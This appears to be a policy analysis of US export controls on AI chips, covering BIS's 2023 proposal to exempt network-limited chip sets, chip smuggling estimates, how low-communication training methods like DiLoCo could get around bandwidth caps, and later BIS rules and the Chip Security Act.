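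The sample can be small because BIS would only need to find one of many missing chips. If there are S controlled chips abroad and smugglers have taken N of them, the number of inspections needed to find at least one with probability p is:

Inspections = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

Fist and Grunewald estimated that there were about 1 million chips in total. If 10,000 were missing, a randomly chosen chip would have a 99 per cent chance of being in its proper place, and the chance of finding 229 in a row in place would be only 10 per cent. BIS would therefore need 229 inspections to be 90 per cent confident of detecting a loss of that size. Repeating the test every six months would take about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips. This would add little disruption for data centres, since Fist and Grunewald estimated that about 5 per cent of their chips fail each year, or 100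 in every 2,000.

A programme able to inspect 30,000 chips a year would cost about $11 million, or around 5 per cent of BIS's 2023 budget, most of it for staff. A pilot might cost less than $1 million.

Fist and Grunewald chose 10,000 missing chips as their threshold because a large training cluster needs about that many. By the same formula, detecting the loss of 256 chips would take about 9,000 inspections every six months if 1 million chips were abroad, which the programme they costed could manage. With 10 million chips abroad, BIS would need ten times as many inspections, more than that programme could carry out. Like a network limit, random inspections work better against one very large cluster than against many small ones.

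A registry needs no new silicon and covers chips already sold, but it would be little use for policing exempted chips in China. According to Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit BIS's investigations there. In other countries, an inspection could also reveal whether an owner had tampered with a limited chip. Fist and Grunewald suggested that BIS keep spare chips to replace those under inspection, but a fixed set of chips would reject a spare unless someone authorised it to join.

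The CNAS comment also proposes new country groups based on the risk of smuggling. BIS uses country groups to decide which exports need a licence, but it created the existing ones for older concerns, such as arms embargoes and missile technology. According to CSET, in January 2024 exporters needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates but not to India. Yet Fist and Grunewald had named India and the Emirates among nine places where they wanted local authorities to check buyers. New groups could also have helped BIS decide where to require hardware limits and where ordinary chips were safe to sell.

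### What happened to the smuggling forecast

The CNAS comment repeats a forecast from the 2023 paper that, unless BIS significantly changed its enforcement, buyers linked to China might be able to smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year by 2025. The forecast was very uncertain, and the simulations behind it gave results from hundreds to hundreds of thousands.

Smuggling grew more than Grunewald and Fist had thought most likely. They later estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, 11 times their median forecast of 12,500. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the figure for 2025 at 280,000, with a range of 110,000 to 751,000. Its median estimate of all the computing power smuggled through 2025 is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's total.

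Nobody has counted these chips, so Grunewald and Fist extrapolated from news reports, and Epoch AI used parts of their method to estimate sales inside China. Epoch AI made a second estimate from indictments and reports of missing chips, many of them unproven, and got a broadly similar result. As another check, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compared trade statistics and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

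The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, suggests that a registry could have been useful. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. It remains unproven that the other 50,000 went to China. With more than a third of the chips unaccounted for, a random check of ten would have had a 99 per cent chance of including a missing one.

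By 2025, Grunewald and Fist wanted the chips themselves to help with enforcement. BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. The two proposed software that would let an owner prove a chip was not in China, and suggested that BIS make regular proof a condition of importing chips. The proposal resembles the location checks that Nvidia announced for foreign cloud companies in November 2026.

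Smuggling on this scale weakens both sides of the argument over Question 2. A laboratory that can buy 5,000 unrestricted H100s on the black market does not need to defeat the limits on 20 fixed sets. But the exemption would also have added less to China's computing power than BIS might have feared in 2023, because so many unrestricted chips were getting in anyway.

### CSET's case for leaving cloud access open

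A Chinese company can also avoid the export controls legally by renting chips in another country. CSET advised BIS not to stop American cloud companies from serving Chinese customers. It was most worried about Chinese cloud companies' data centres abroad, and the October 2023 rule had already restricted those companies' chip purchases. It found little public evidence that developers in China were using foreign clouds to train frontier models. Chinese law restricts sending important data abroad, and CSET expected organisations doing military work to avoid foreign clouds for fear of exposing their data.

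CSET also thought a ban would do more harm than good. BIS treats cloud computing as a service, not an export, so it could restrict only transactions involving American companies or people. A foreign cloud company could keep selling to Chinese customers by taking Americans off its China sales team. Yotta, an Indian cloud company, had already ordered 16,000 H100s and planned to order another 16,000. Like BSA, CSET feared that a ban could speed up the development of Chinese AI chips by giving Chinese chipmakers more customers. The US government would also lose a chance to learn about Chinese AI development by requiring cloud companies to report how much their Chinese customers used controlled chips.

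CSET warned that the problem could grow if foreign chips pulled further ahead of those available in China, and it has since become much larger. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

The restriction on Chinese companies' purchases abroad also proved less reliable than CSET had expected. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reported that the Commerce Department had cancelled a rule without clarifying whether a licence requirement still applied (FDD, 2026). This left a loophole for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries. Orders from Southeast Asia surged over the following year, but it is unclear how many chips these subsidiaries bought. When the department issued guidance,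 it let companies keep using, for the time being, controlled hardware they had bought without a licence.

Cloud access affects who would want a network-limited chip. A company that needs 10,000 chips for one training run can rent them abroad with no limit on how they work together. By CSET's reasoning, organisations with military or intelligence data are the least able to do this, so they would have more reason to want fast chips at home. If they were training the specialised models described in the CNAS comment, one set of network-limited chips might be enough. This conclusion appears in neither comment, but it is a more serious objection to the exemption than anything the chip industry told BIS about security. BIS could still prohibit sales to known military users, but it would struggle to stop another Chinese buyer from reselling the chips to them.

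### Recognising a large training run

BIS also wanted cloud companies to recognise customers of any nationality who were training large models with dangerous capabilities. CSET thought a threshold based on computing power was imperfect but probably the best available test. If the threshold was too low, cloud companies would flag more models than anyone could easily review, and if it was too high, they would miss smaller models that were still dangerous.

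CSET knew of no standard definition of "capabilities of concern". A model can acquire such capabilities late in its development, and its developers may not discover them until long after training. CSET suggested that BIS could avoid judging which models have these capabilities by treating all large models alike and deciding what to do based on who the customer was. A cloud company can at least try to identify its customers, and it can close their accounts. A network limit can't identify customers or close accounts, so it has to rely on cluster size.

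CSET also raised the possibility of requiring licences to export model weights. Such a requirement would have mattered more if BIS had exempted network-limited chips, because those chips can run models trained elsewhere.

CSET warned that developers can also disguise the size of a training run by dividing the work among data centres, and perhaps among several cloud companies, so that no single company handles enough to reach the threshold. The owner of several fixed sets of chips could try the same approach, using a training method that needs very little communication between the sets.

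## Would a network limit stop large training runs?

CSET warned that developers could divide a training run among data centres, citing a Google DeepMind paper published in November 2023, during the comment period. The paper describes DiLoCo, a method of training one model on separate groups of chips with slow connections between them. A company that bought several fixed sets would have such groups, so it might be able to train a very large model without breaking any of the hardware.

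One set of 256 H100s would take about six years to do a training run of GPT-4's size, so 25 sets could do the same amount of computing in three months. Whether the limit would work depends on how much of that computing the slow links between sets would waste.

### Averaging after every step

In ordinary training, groups of chips each process part of the training text and have to average their updates after every step. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says the chips update one another several times a second. The case for a network limit depends on this need for constant exchange. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls fast links a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems.

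Suppose several sets train a model with 70 billion parameters, and each set processes 4 million tokens per step.

Exchange: 70 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 140 GB, or 140 seconds at 1 GB/s

Computing: 6 × 70 billion × 4 million ÷ (1.02 × 10¹⁷ operations per second) ≈ 17 seconds

Each set would compute for 17 seconds and then wait for 140, so it would be computing only about a tenth of the time. Together, the 25 sets would do less work than three sets that never had to wait. Splitting one batch of 4 million tokens among all 25 would be worse, because each set would compute for less than a second before every 140-second wait.

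Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) makes a similar calculation for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Ordinary training would take 5,000 years over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits per second. BIS's limit allows speeds about 130 times faster, but ordinary training would still take almost 40 years, so the limit works very well against it.

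If the sets exchange their updates only every 500 steps, they compute for 2.3 hours and then spend the same 140 seconds on the exchange, which is 1.7 per cent of the total time.

These figures are simplified. Sets that pass their updates around a ring each send almost two copies instead of one, which would raise the time lost to about 3 per cent. Faster chips finish their 500 steps sooner, so a set four times as fast would lose about 6 per cent. Developers can reduce the lost time by compressing the updates or sending them while the chips keep computing. The example's 25 sets process 100 million tokens per step, which is a lot, though Epoch AI gives 63 million for DeepSeek-V3. The biggest assumption is that a model trained this way would be as good as one trained normally, which only experiments can test.

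### DiLoCo in 2023

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with eight workers, each standing for a separate group of chips. Every worker starts a round with the same model, trains alone for 500 steps on its own part of the data, and then calculates how much its parameters have changed. The workers average these changes and use the average, with some momentum from earlier rounds, to update the shared model for the next round.

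For the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 150 million parameters normally for 24,000 steps. The eight workers then trained it for another 64,000 steps, exchanging updates only 128 times. The final model had a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Ordinary training with the same amount of computing and data reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

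Other results were less promising for linking many sets. Going from 8 workers to 64 lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, even though the 64 workers did eight times as much computing. The largest model had 400 million parameters, less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's 175 billion. In January 2024, BIS could reasonably have read the paper as a warning that its limit might fail, but not as proof that it would.

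### From 400 million parameters to 72 billion

In July 2024, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann published an open version of the method in *OpenDiLoCo*. They trained a model across three countries on two continents while keeping the chips busy 90 to 95 per cent of the time, and showed that the method worked for models of about a billion parameters. The company Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s in 14 groups. According to Epoch AI, the groups trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates.

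Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google (2025) measured how much quality models of different sizes lose under the method in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. With eight copies of the model training separately, the prediction error was 3.9 per cent higher than in ordinary training at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1 per cent higher at 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, two copies did 0.19 per cent better than ordinary training and four did 0.29 per cent worse. On the curves the researchers had fitted to smaller models, four copies should have been slightly ahead by that size. The loss shrinks as models grow, but those curves seem somewhat optimistic.

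Charles and colleagues also simulated the bandwidth needed to train larger models. For Meta's Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, ordinary training would need 126.5 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing half the time. With an exchange every 300 steps, 0.7 gigabits per second would be enough to do the same, and 13.3 would keep them computing 95 per cent of the time. BIS's 1 GB/s, or 8 gigabits per second, falls between those last two figures.

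Google has since trained a model over links slower than BIS's limit. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than ordinary training would run over such links. The new version lets each group continue without waiting for the others and sends the model in small pieces in the background. The technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by the Decoupled DiLoCo Team, compares quality for models of up to 9 billion parameters. At that size, a model trained by eight groups averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on image benchmarks, against 67.8 and 56.2 for ordinary training. Compressing the updates from 16 bits per value to 4 raised the prediction error by 0.09 per cent, but compressing them to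 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used only 2 bits per transmitted value and trained a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant contributed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and communicated over an ordinary internet connection. From every 4,096 values in an update, a participant sends only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, which reduces an update for the whole model from 288 GB to about 2 GB. Each participant keeps whatever it did not send and adds it to later updates, which is probably why such severe compression did so little harm.

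The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained normally on almost twice as many tokens. It did worse on some tests of common sense, such as WinoGrande, where it scored 75.9 per cent against 80.4. The comparison is rough because the two models learned from different data. Low-communication training can also go badly. When Lidin and colleagues tested the first version of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained with a different method, it scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

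The table uses the same rule of six operations per parameter per token to estimate the computing in these runs, and shows how long one of BIS's sets would take to do as much.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Time on one set of 256 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 10-billion-parameter test (2025) | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.4 days |
| Decoupled DiLoCo's failure test (2026) | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3.0 × 10²² | 3 days |
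| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 7 days |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 33 days |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 54 days |

One intact set could have completed any of these runs in less than two months. The runs show that training can work over slow links and can produce a good model of the size in the worked example. But nobody has published a low-communication run large enough to need several of BIS's sets, let alone 25.

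### How large the penalty might be

Epoch AI estimated the penalty from Google's measurements. Going from one group to eight costs as much quality as dividing the computing budget by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the computing needed for n groups grows by this factor:

Extra computing = 1.5^(log₈ n)

The factor is about 6 for 10,000 groups and about 1.9 for 25 fixed sets, so 25 sets would fall well short of matching GPT-4's training run in three months. To do so, a company would need about 55 sets, or 14,000 chips, instead of 6,400 in an ordinary cluster.

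This extrapolation could be wrong in either direction. The penalty seems to shrink in larger models, but Google's scaling study stopped at eight groups, and the Decoupled DiLoCo Team found slightly worse results with 16. Other researchers still see flaws in the basic method. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) argues that it reduces communication but combines the updates less well, and *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes the exchange as using a lot of bandwidth and being easily disrupted by slow or failed workers.

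Epoch AI concluded that training models as large as today's largest over the internet is probably feasible, but that the groups attempting it are unlikely to assemble enough chips this decade. At the end of 2025, these groups' largest runs used about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models. Their shortage of chips is a weak argument for BIS's limit, because a company with many fixed sets would already have the chips. The company would also own all of them, could keep them in one building and would have far faster links than a volunteer at home.

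*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link several data centres from communities that train over the internet. The owner of many fixed sets has the money and control of a large company, but connections closer to those of an internet community. Even large companies avoid splitting a run when they can. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI gives the example of a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but expects developers to build much bigger single sites first. This preference suggests that splitting a run is inconvenient, but not that it would stop a developer with no alternative.

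### Reinforcement learning and finished models

BIS wrote Question 2 when training a large model mostly meant having it predict huge amounts of text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning heavily. In this method, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better answers more likely. Generating the answers takes more chip time than learning from them, according to Epoch AI, and different groups of chips can generate answers separately.

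Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 is the largest example that Epoch AI found. More than 800 computers generated answers for a 32-billion-parameter model, using four times as much computing as the machines that updated it. The answers could come from a version of the model a few steps out of date, so the computers could keep working while they waited for the new version.

With fixed sets, one set could update a 70-billion-parameter model while the others generated answers. The updating set would need 140 seconds to send out each new version, and it would send only one copy, because an ordinary server outside the sets could pass it on to all the others at once. The answers would use almost no bandwidth, since 10 million tokens at two bytes each come to 20 megabytes. A network limit would therefore barely slow this arrangement. The developer could also start from an existing model, as INTELLECT-2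 did with QwQ-32B, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The updating would still have to fit in one set or suffer the drawbacks of low-communication training. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in a single cluster.

Running a finished model needs even less communication. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a set could generate at best about 730,000 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. That is about 1.5 megabytes of text per second, or 0.15 per cent of BIS's limit. Even a model too large for one machine can run over slow links. BigScience's *Petals* splits models among volunteers' computers and generates up to six tokens per second with Llama 2 70B, which is enough for a chatbot.

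Exempting inference is riskier than it looked in 2023, when BIS left it out of Question 2. A buyer can now also use inference to improve a model, so a limit that affects only communication between sets of chips leaves more of the development process untouched.

### Models that need less computing

Better model designs have also increased how much a single set of chips can train. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an open project that is training one with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. An earlier model of this kind trained 3.6 times as fast in practice as the project's conventional recipe (6.7 times in theory), so one fixed set could do the work of almost four.

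Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Stanford's run to train a 535-billion-parameter model uses 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems for about three months. Each system has 72 chips, for a total of 792. With 256 of the same chips, the run would take a little over nine months, which is slow but feasible for a buyer willing to wait.

However, the links between sets slow this design more. The sets must exchange all 535 billion parameters, which takes 18 minutes at 1 GB/s, but they compute with only 23 billion for each token. With 4 million tokens per step, 500 steps take 45 minutes, so the sets would spend 28 per cent of their time on the exchange, compared with 1.7 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter model. Compression to 4 bits would reduce the 28 per cent to about 9 per cent. In simulations by Charles and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts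 model, likewise needed about twice the bandwidth of Llama 3 to keep its chips computing 95 per cent of the time.

### Making the limit stricter

A defender of the limit can fairly reply that it would still be hard to get around. By Epoch AI's rule, a GPT-4-sized run on fixed sets would take more than twice as many chips as an ordinary one. It would also take more skill. Lidin and colleagues had to change their training schedule mid-run because fewer participants joined than expected, and adjust it again when progress stalled. A company with its own chips wouldn't depend on participants joining, but its progress might still stall.

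A cluster of 14,000 H100s running at half their usual efficiency is poor value compared with an ordinary cluster, but it is a large gain over having no H100s. The second comparison is the relevant one, because BIS was deciding whether to allow sales of chips that China could not otherwise buy legally.

BIS could have lowered the cap. The table shows the share of time a set of chips would lose in the 70-billion-parameter example. It counts one outgoing copy per exchange and assumes that the chips stop computing while they send it.

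| Network limit | Exchange after every step | Every 500 steps | Every 30 steps, compressed as for Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 89% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 10 megabytes per second | 99.9% | 63% | 28% |
| 1 megabit per second | over 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

A cap of 10 megabytes per second would be a nuisance, but developers could avoid much of the delay by sending updates in the background. At 1 megabit per second, every method in the table fails. A developer could try combining the strongest compression with 500 steps between exchanges, which would reduce the loss to about 65 per cent if the model still learned well.

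Such a low cap would ruin the product if it applied in both directions, because loading a 70-billion-parameter model would take 13 days. If BIS capped only outgoing data, as its wording allowed, a customer could still send out about 60,000 tokens of text per second, but would need more than a day to extract even a 7-billion-parameter model after training it. A strict outgoing cap therefore seems the most promising version of BIS's idea. It would do little to limit reinforcement learning on models small enough to compress and send occasionally, and nothing to limit inference.

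Reducing the size of the sets would hinder large training runs only modestly, because if each smaller set kept its own 1 GB/s allowance, the same number of chips would have more bandwidth in total. By Epoch AI's rule, completing a GPT-4-sized run in three months would take about 23,000 chips in 720 sets of 32, compared with 14,000 chips in sets of 256. The smaller sets would also inconvenience many more legitimate customers.

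Smaller sets would have a stronger effect because they have less memory. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and an H100 has 80 GB. A set of 256 could therefore hold a model of up to about 1.3 trillion parameters, a set of 32 about 160 billion, and a set of eight about 40 billion, before allowing for other data. A developer with a larger model would have to split it between sets, which would then have to exchange intermediate results for every batch. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis Research has compressed such exchanges by up to 100 times, but only for models of about 8 billion parameters. Chips with more memory would weaken this restriction, as they already have for Covenant-72B's participants.

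Adding licences to the fixed sets would help more than either change, because BIS could then limit each buyer's total computing regardless of how the sets communicate. If a buyer obtained extra licences through other companies, the slow links would still waste part of the computing. But BIS would have to keep supervising every customer.

### A test at the right scale

Nobody has measured how much extra computing a large number of sets would need to match an ordinary cluster. A laboratory could find out by training the same model on the same data in one cluster, and then on 8, 16, 32 and 64 groups, each behind a metered 1 GB/s link. It would record how much computing each arrangement took to reach the same prediction error. With 70 billion parameters and 10²⁴ operations, each run would use about twice as much computing as Covenant-72B's. The laboratory should repeat the test with a mixture-of-experts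 model and with a lower outgoing cap.

Epoch AI's rule predicts a factor of 2.25 for 64 groups. If the actual factor were close to that, a buyer could overcome BIS's limit by buying roughly twice as many chips. If it were ten or more, 64 groups could do at most about six groups' worth of useful training, and the limit would be a serious barrier even with the best methods now known.

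## What BIS and Congress did afterwards

BIS seems never to have published a reply to the comments on Question 2, and it has not created the exemption. Under the chip rules it has issued since January 2024, the treatment of a sale depends on the chip's speed and memory, the destination and the customer. BIS does not seem to have explained why it left out built-in limits. Congress has come close to requiring a different kind of security measure, which would help reveal where exported chips have gone.

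### Corrections and new rules in 2024 and 2025

BIS had an early opportunity to follow up on its request in April 2024, when it corrected errors in the October 2023 rule. Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) split the exception for gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips into one for sales to China, which requires advance notice, and one for sales elsewhere, which does not. An exporter's notice now had to give the chip's TPP and performance density and include a datasheet or similar document showing what the company designed the chip for and how it marketed it.

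BIS also replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for less sensitive chips under two of its other controls. It excluded from this change data-centre chips that reach the 3A090.a limits, the chips Question 2 was mainly about.

One of the April corrections closed a gap that BIS had created by accident in 2023. That year it added separate subentries to the control list for computers containing a controlled AI chip, which freed some of those computers from an older licence requirement that covers every country except Canada. An exporter could in principle have escaped the older requirement by adding an AI chip to a computer. An exemption for network-limited chips would have needed careful drafting to avoid similar gaps, because computers containing AI chips fall under many entries.

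In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI accelerator with data. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* also describes a new exception for less advanced chip factories and eight "red flags" to help exporters recognise risky sales. None of these measures depends on technical limits built into AI accelerators.

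BIS issued two more rules in January 2025. Under one, chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise, for example because BIS has approved the designer. That rule deals with the subject of Question 3, which was how a factory could recognise a controlled chip.

BIS also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to most of the world. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS wanted destinations and companies that accepted certain security measures to have access to large clusters of advanced chips. These measures applied to the buyers and their data centres. A separate exception let a buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries import chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence.

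That exception limited cluster size by counting sales. A customer could connect all 1,700 chips at full speed, and several customers could pool their allowances if nobody noticed. A fixed set would have made pooling harder, but BIS could introduce an allowance without waiting for new chips. In the end, BIS used neither limit. In May 2025, shortly before most of the rule was due to become binding, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, which it never enforced.

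### The H200 rule and its laboratory tests

The January 2026 rule on chips such as Nvidia's H200 came closest to the bargain in Question 2, because it offered easier exports to China in return for specific conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security required chips to have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it qualifies unmodified. A faster chip would still face a presumption of denial, even with a perfect network limit.

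Applicants also have to report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, which is how fast it can communicate with other chips. BIS capped this figure in 2022, but the new rule sets no maximum for it and does not restrict how many of the chips a Chinese customer connects.

Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test a sample of the chips and confirm the figures in the application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the tests as verifying "performance and security", but the figures listed in the rule all concern performance.

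Such a laboratory could easily check that a network limit works when nobody is tampering with it. Judging whether a government with several years and a large budget could remove the limit would take different skills, which the rule does not require. Still, outside testing before export is something BIS lacked in 2023, and any future exemption could use it.

The remaining conditions rely on paperwork. For each chip model, an exporter may send China at most half as much computing power as it has shipped to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen remote users of the chips, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places. A buyer that rents out the chips must also promise not to pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.

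### Conditions on buyers instead of chips

In July 2026, BIS made a larger exception for the United Arab Emirates, allowing its government and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. BIS cited the country's military partnership with the United States, its commitment to preventing diversion and its promised investment in American data centres. The chips did not have to contain any new security feature.

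In early 2026 there were also reports of a draft rule that would have tied licensing to how much computing power a customer bought. BIS had not announced such a rule by mid-November.

The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send chips to overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes American companies that meet reporting requirements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) adds that factories now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption about advanced chips. The rule also formally removed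 the AI Diffusion Rule.

On cloud computing, the government has thus done roughly what Georgetown's CSET advised against in its answer to Question 1. It has also tried to separate harmless uses from dangerous ones, as the Future of Life Institute wanted, but by having data centres investigate their customers. The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, so a data centre has to find out whether its Chinese customer is running a recommender or training a large model. CSET and the cloud industry had both warned that customers can disguise or hide such work.

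Even if BIS favoured the exemption, it might not make the final decision. BIS disclosed in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule. The rule is open for comment for 60 days, until mid-January 2027.

### Proposals to reward secure chips

People outside government continued to propose rewarding secure chips with easier exports. In January 2024, CNAS suggested basing licences on a chip's features, and that December it published a primer proposing conditional licensing. A 2025 proposal for a "High Security" certification was closer to BIS's example, since it named fixed sets and bandwidth limits.

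Conditional licensing would give BIS more control than an exemption. BIS would learn who each buyer was, and it could refuse the next sale if someone broke the security feature. A certification would help chipmakers more, if BIS published the standard before they began designing. Neither idea addresses chips that have already been delivered when an attacker finds a flaw.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House took up a narrower idea and recommended that the Commerce Department and other agencies explore using location checks on advanced AI chips to keep them out of countries of concern. The recommendation did not include easier access to the Chinese market for chipmakers in return.

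### What the Chip Security Act would require

Two months earlier, members of Congress had introduced a bill on the same subject, the Chip Security Act. It would make the Commerce Department require security measures for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that the department could learn whether someone had diverted them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, cited a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200.

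FDD Action's other example, chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC found inside Huawei's AI processors, is less relevant to the bill because Huawei would have no reason to put an American location check in its own processor. The presumption for chip factories addresses that problem better.

The name of the bill suggests new hardware, but a chipmaker might not have to change its chips at all. A July 2025 text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several acceptable measures:

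- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic certificates from an American company that keeps continuous, secure control of the chips
- location checks in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves

The requirement has loosened since then. The August 2025 version of the bill called for a mechanism "that permits location verification" before a chip could leave the country (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 calls for reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable", of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Both versions give the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

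Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that audits are only "periodic", so an owner might know when the inspectors were coming and prepare. The criticism is fair, because the random inspections that Fist and Grunewald proposed depend on giving owners too little time to bring a chip back from China. The Commerce Department could choose random dates under the bill, but the quoted text does not require it to.

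Representative Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered another version in June as an amendment to the House defence bill (Huizenga 2026). It begins with a study, in consultation with the public, of mechanisms that could show whether someone has illegally diverted or accessed a chip. The department would also have to develop incentives for the whole industry to adopt them. This is the closest any of the later proposals comes to repeating Question 2. But a network limit would probably not qualify as one of these mechanisms, because it doesn't show where a chip is or who is using it.

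### Location checks and network limits

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes signals between chip and server as the toughest of the bill's options. Such a check usually works by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time taken sets a maximum distance:

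Maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × signal speed

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away by fibre, or 1,500 if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in Shenzhen. A slow answer proves much less, because ordinary network congestion can delay a message from a chip in the right place.

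The location check needs some of the same security as a fixed set, because someone who copied a chip's private key could use a decoy in Singapore to answer checks meant for a chip in China. But the check doesn't have to measure or slow the chip's traffic, so it avoids the hardest parts of BIS's design. That helps explain why Nvidia could offer location software while nobody has marketed a network limit.

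| | Network limit in Question 2 | Measures in the Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Voluntary, in return for a possible exemption | Compulsory for covered chips sent abroad |
| Purpose | Prevent training on very large clusters | Detect diversion to prohibited places |
| Information sent to others | None | Location signals, audit results or certificates |
| Effect on a legal buyer | Slow links outside its own set | Checks, but no limit on cluster size |
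| Effect on a smuggled chip | The limit stays, if the chip has one | Evidence that the chip is missing |

The measures quoted from the bill would not switch off a smuggled chip, so their value depends on how the Commerce Department responds to a failed check. It could investigate the buyer or stop further sales. A network limit works without such a response, which matters in China, where American officials can rarely investigate.

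A location check also cannot close every route around the controls. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that the rules do not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. The bill applies to chips sent to or within foreign countries, so a chip bought legally in California and then smuggled out might never be subject to the checks.

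### The bill's position in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. Its supporters want to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that the Senate's version would include it along with two other chip bills, and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own.

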